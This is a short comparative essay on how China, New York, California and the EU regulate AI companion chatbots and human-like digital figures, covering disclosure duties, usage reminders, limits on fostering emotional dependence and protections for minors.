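China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence by pandering to users, or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The ban on virtual partners restricts the role an AI can play, but the rules do not limit how human its face or voice can be. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the rules probably do not apply to providers outside China.

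The measures also require a pop-up reminder when a user seems too dependent. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Liu Xiaochun suggests telling users who confuse virtual and real relationships, "This is a machine, not a real person". This message could help someone who has forgotten the difference, but not someone who thinks the machine has feelings.

A separate Chinese draft comes closer to regulating appearance. According to *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026), it covers on-screen "digital humans" that simulate human looks. Interactive ones would have to display a "digital human" label continuously, and nobody could copy an identifiable person's traits without consent. The draft would not ban human-looking figures in general. Consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital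 Virtual Human Information Services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the draft as still under consideration. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's 2026 standards for humanoid robots address physical safety and liability.

American state laws on companion chatbots leave more to the user. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the laws of New York and California with an earlier draft of China's measures. It finds that the American laws let users decide what form a relationship with an AI takes and intervene only in extreme cases, such as suicide and self-harm. This slightly understates what the laws do, because both also require disclosure. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the companion is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires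 a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and further reminders for minors.

The European Union's disclosure duty is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. This exception is reasonable if the aim is to stop people mistaking an AI for a human, but it could exempt an obviously mechanical robot whose large eyes make it seem more able to feel.
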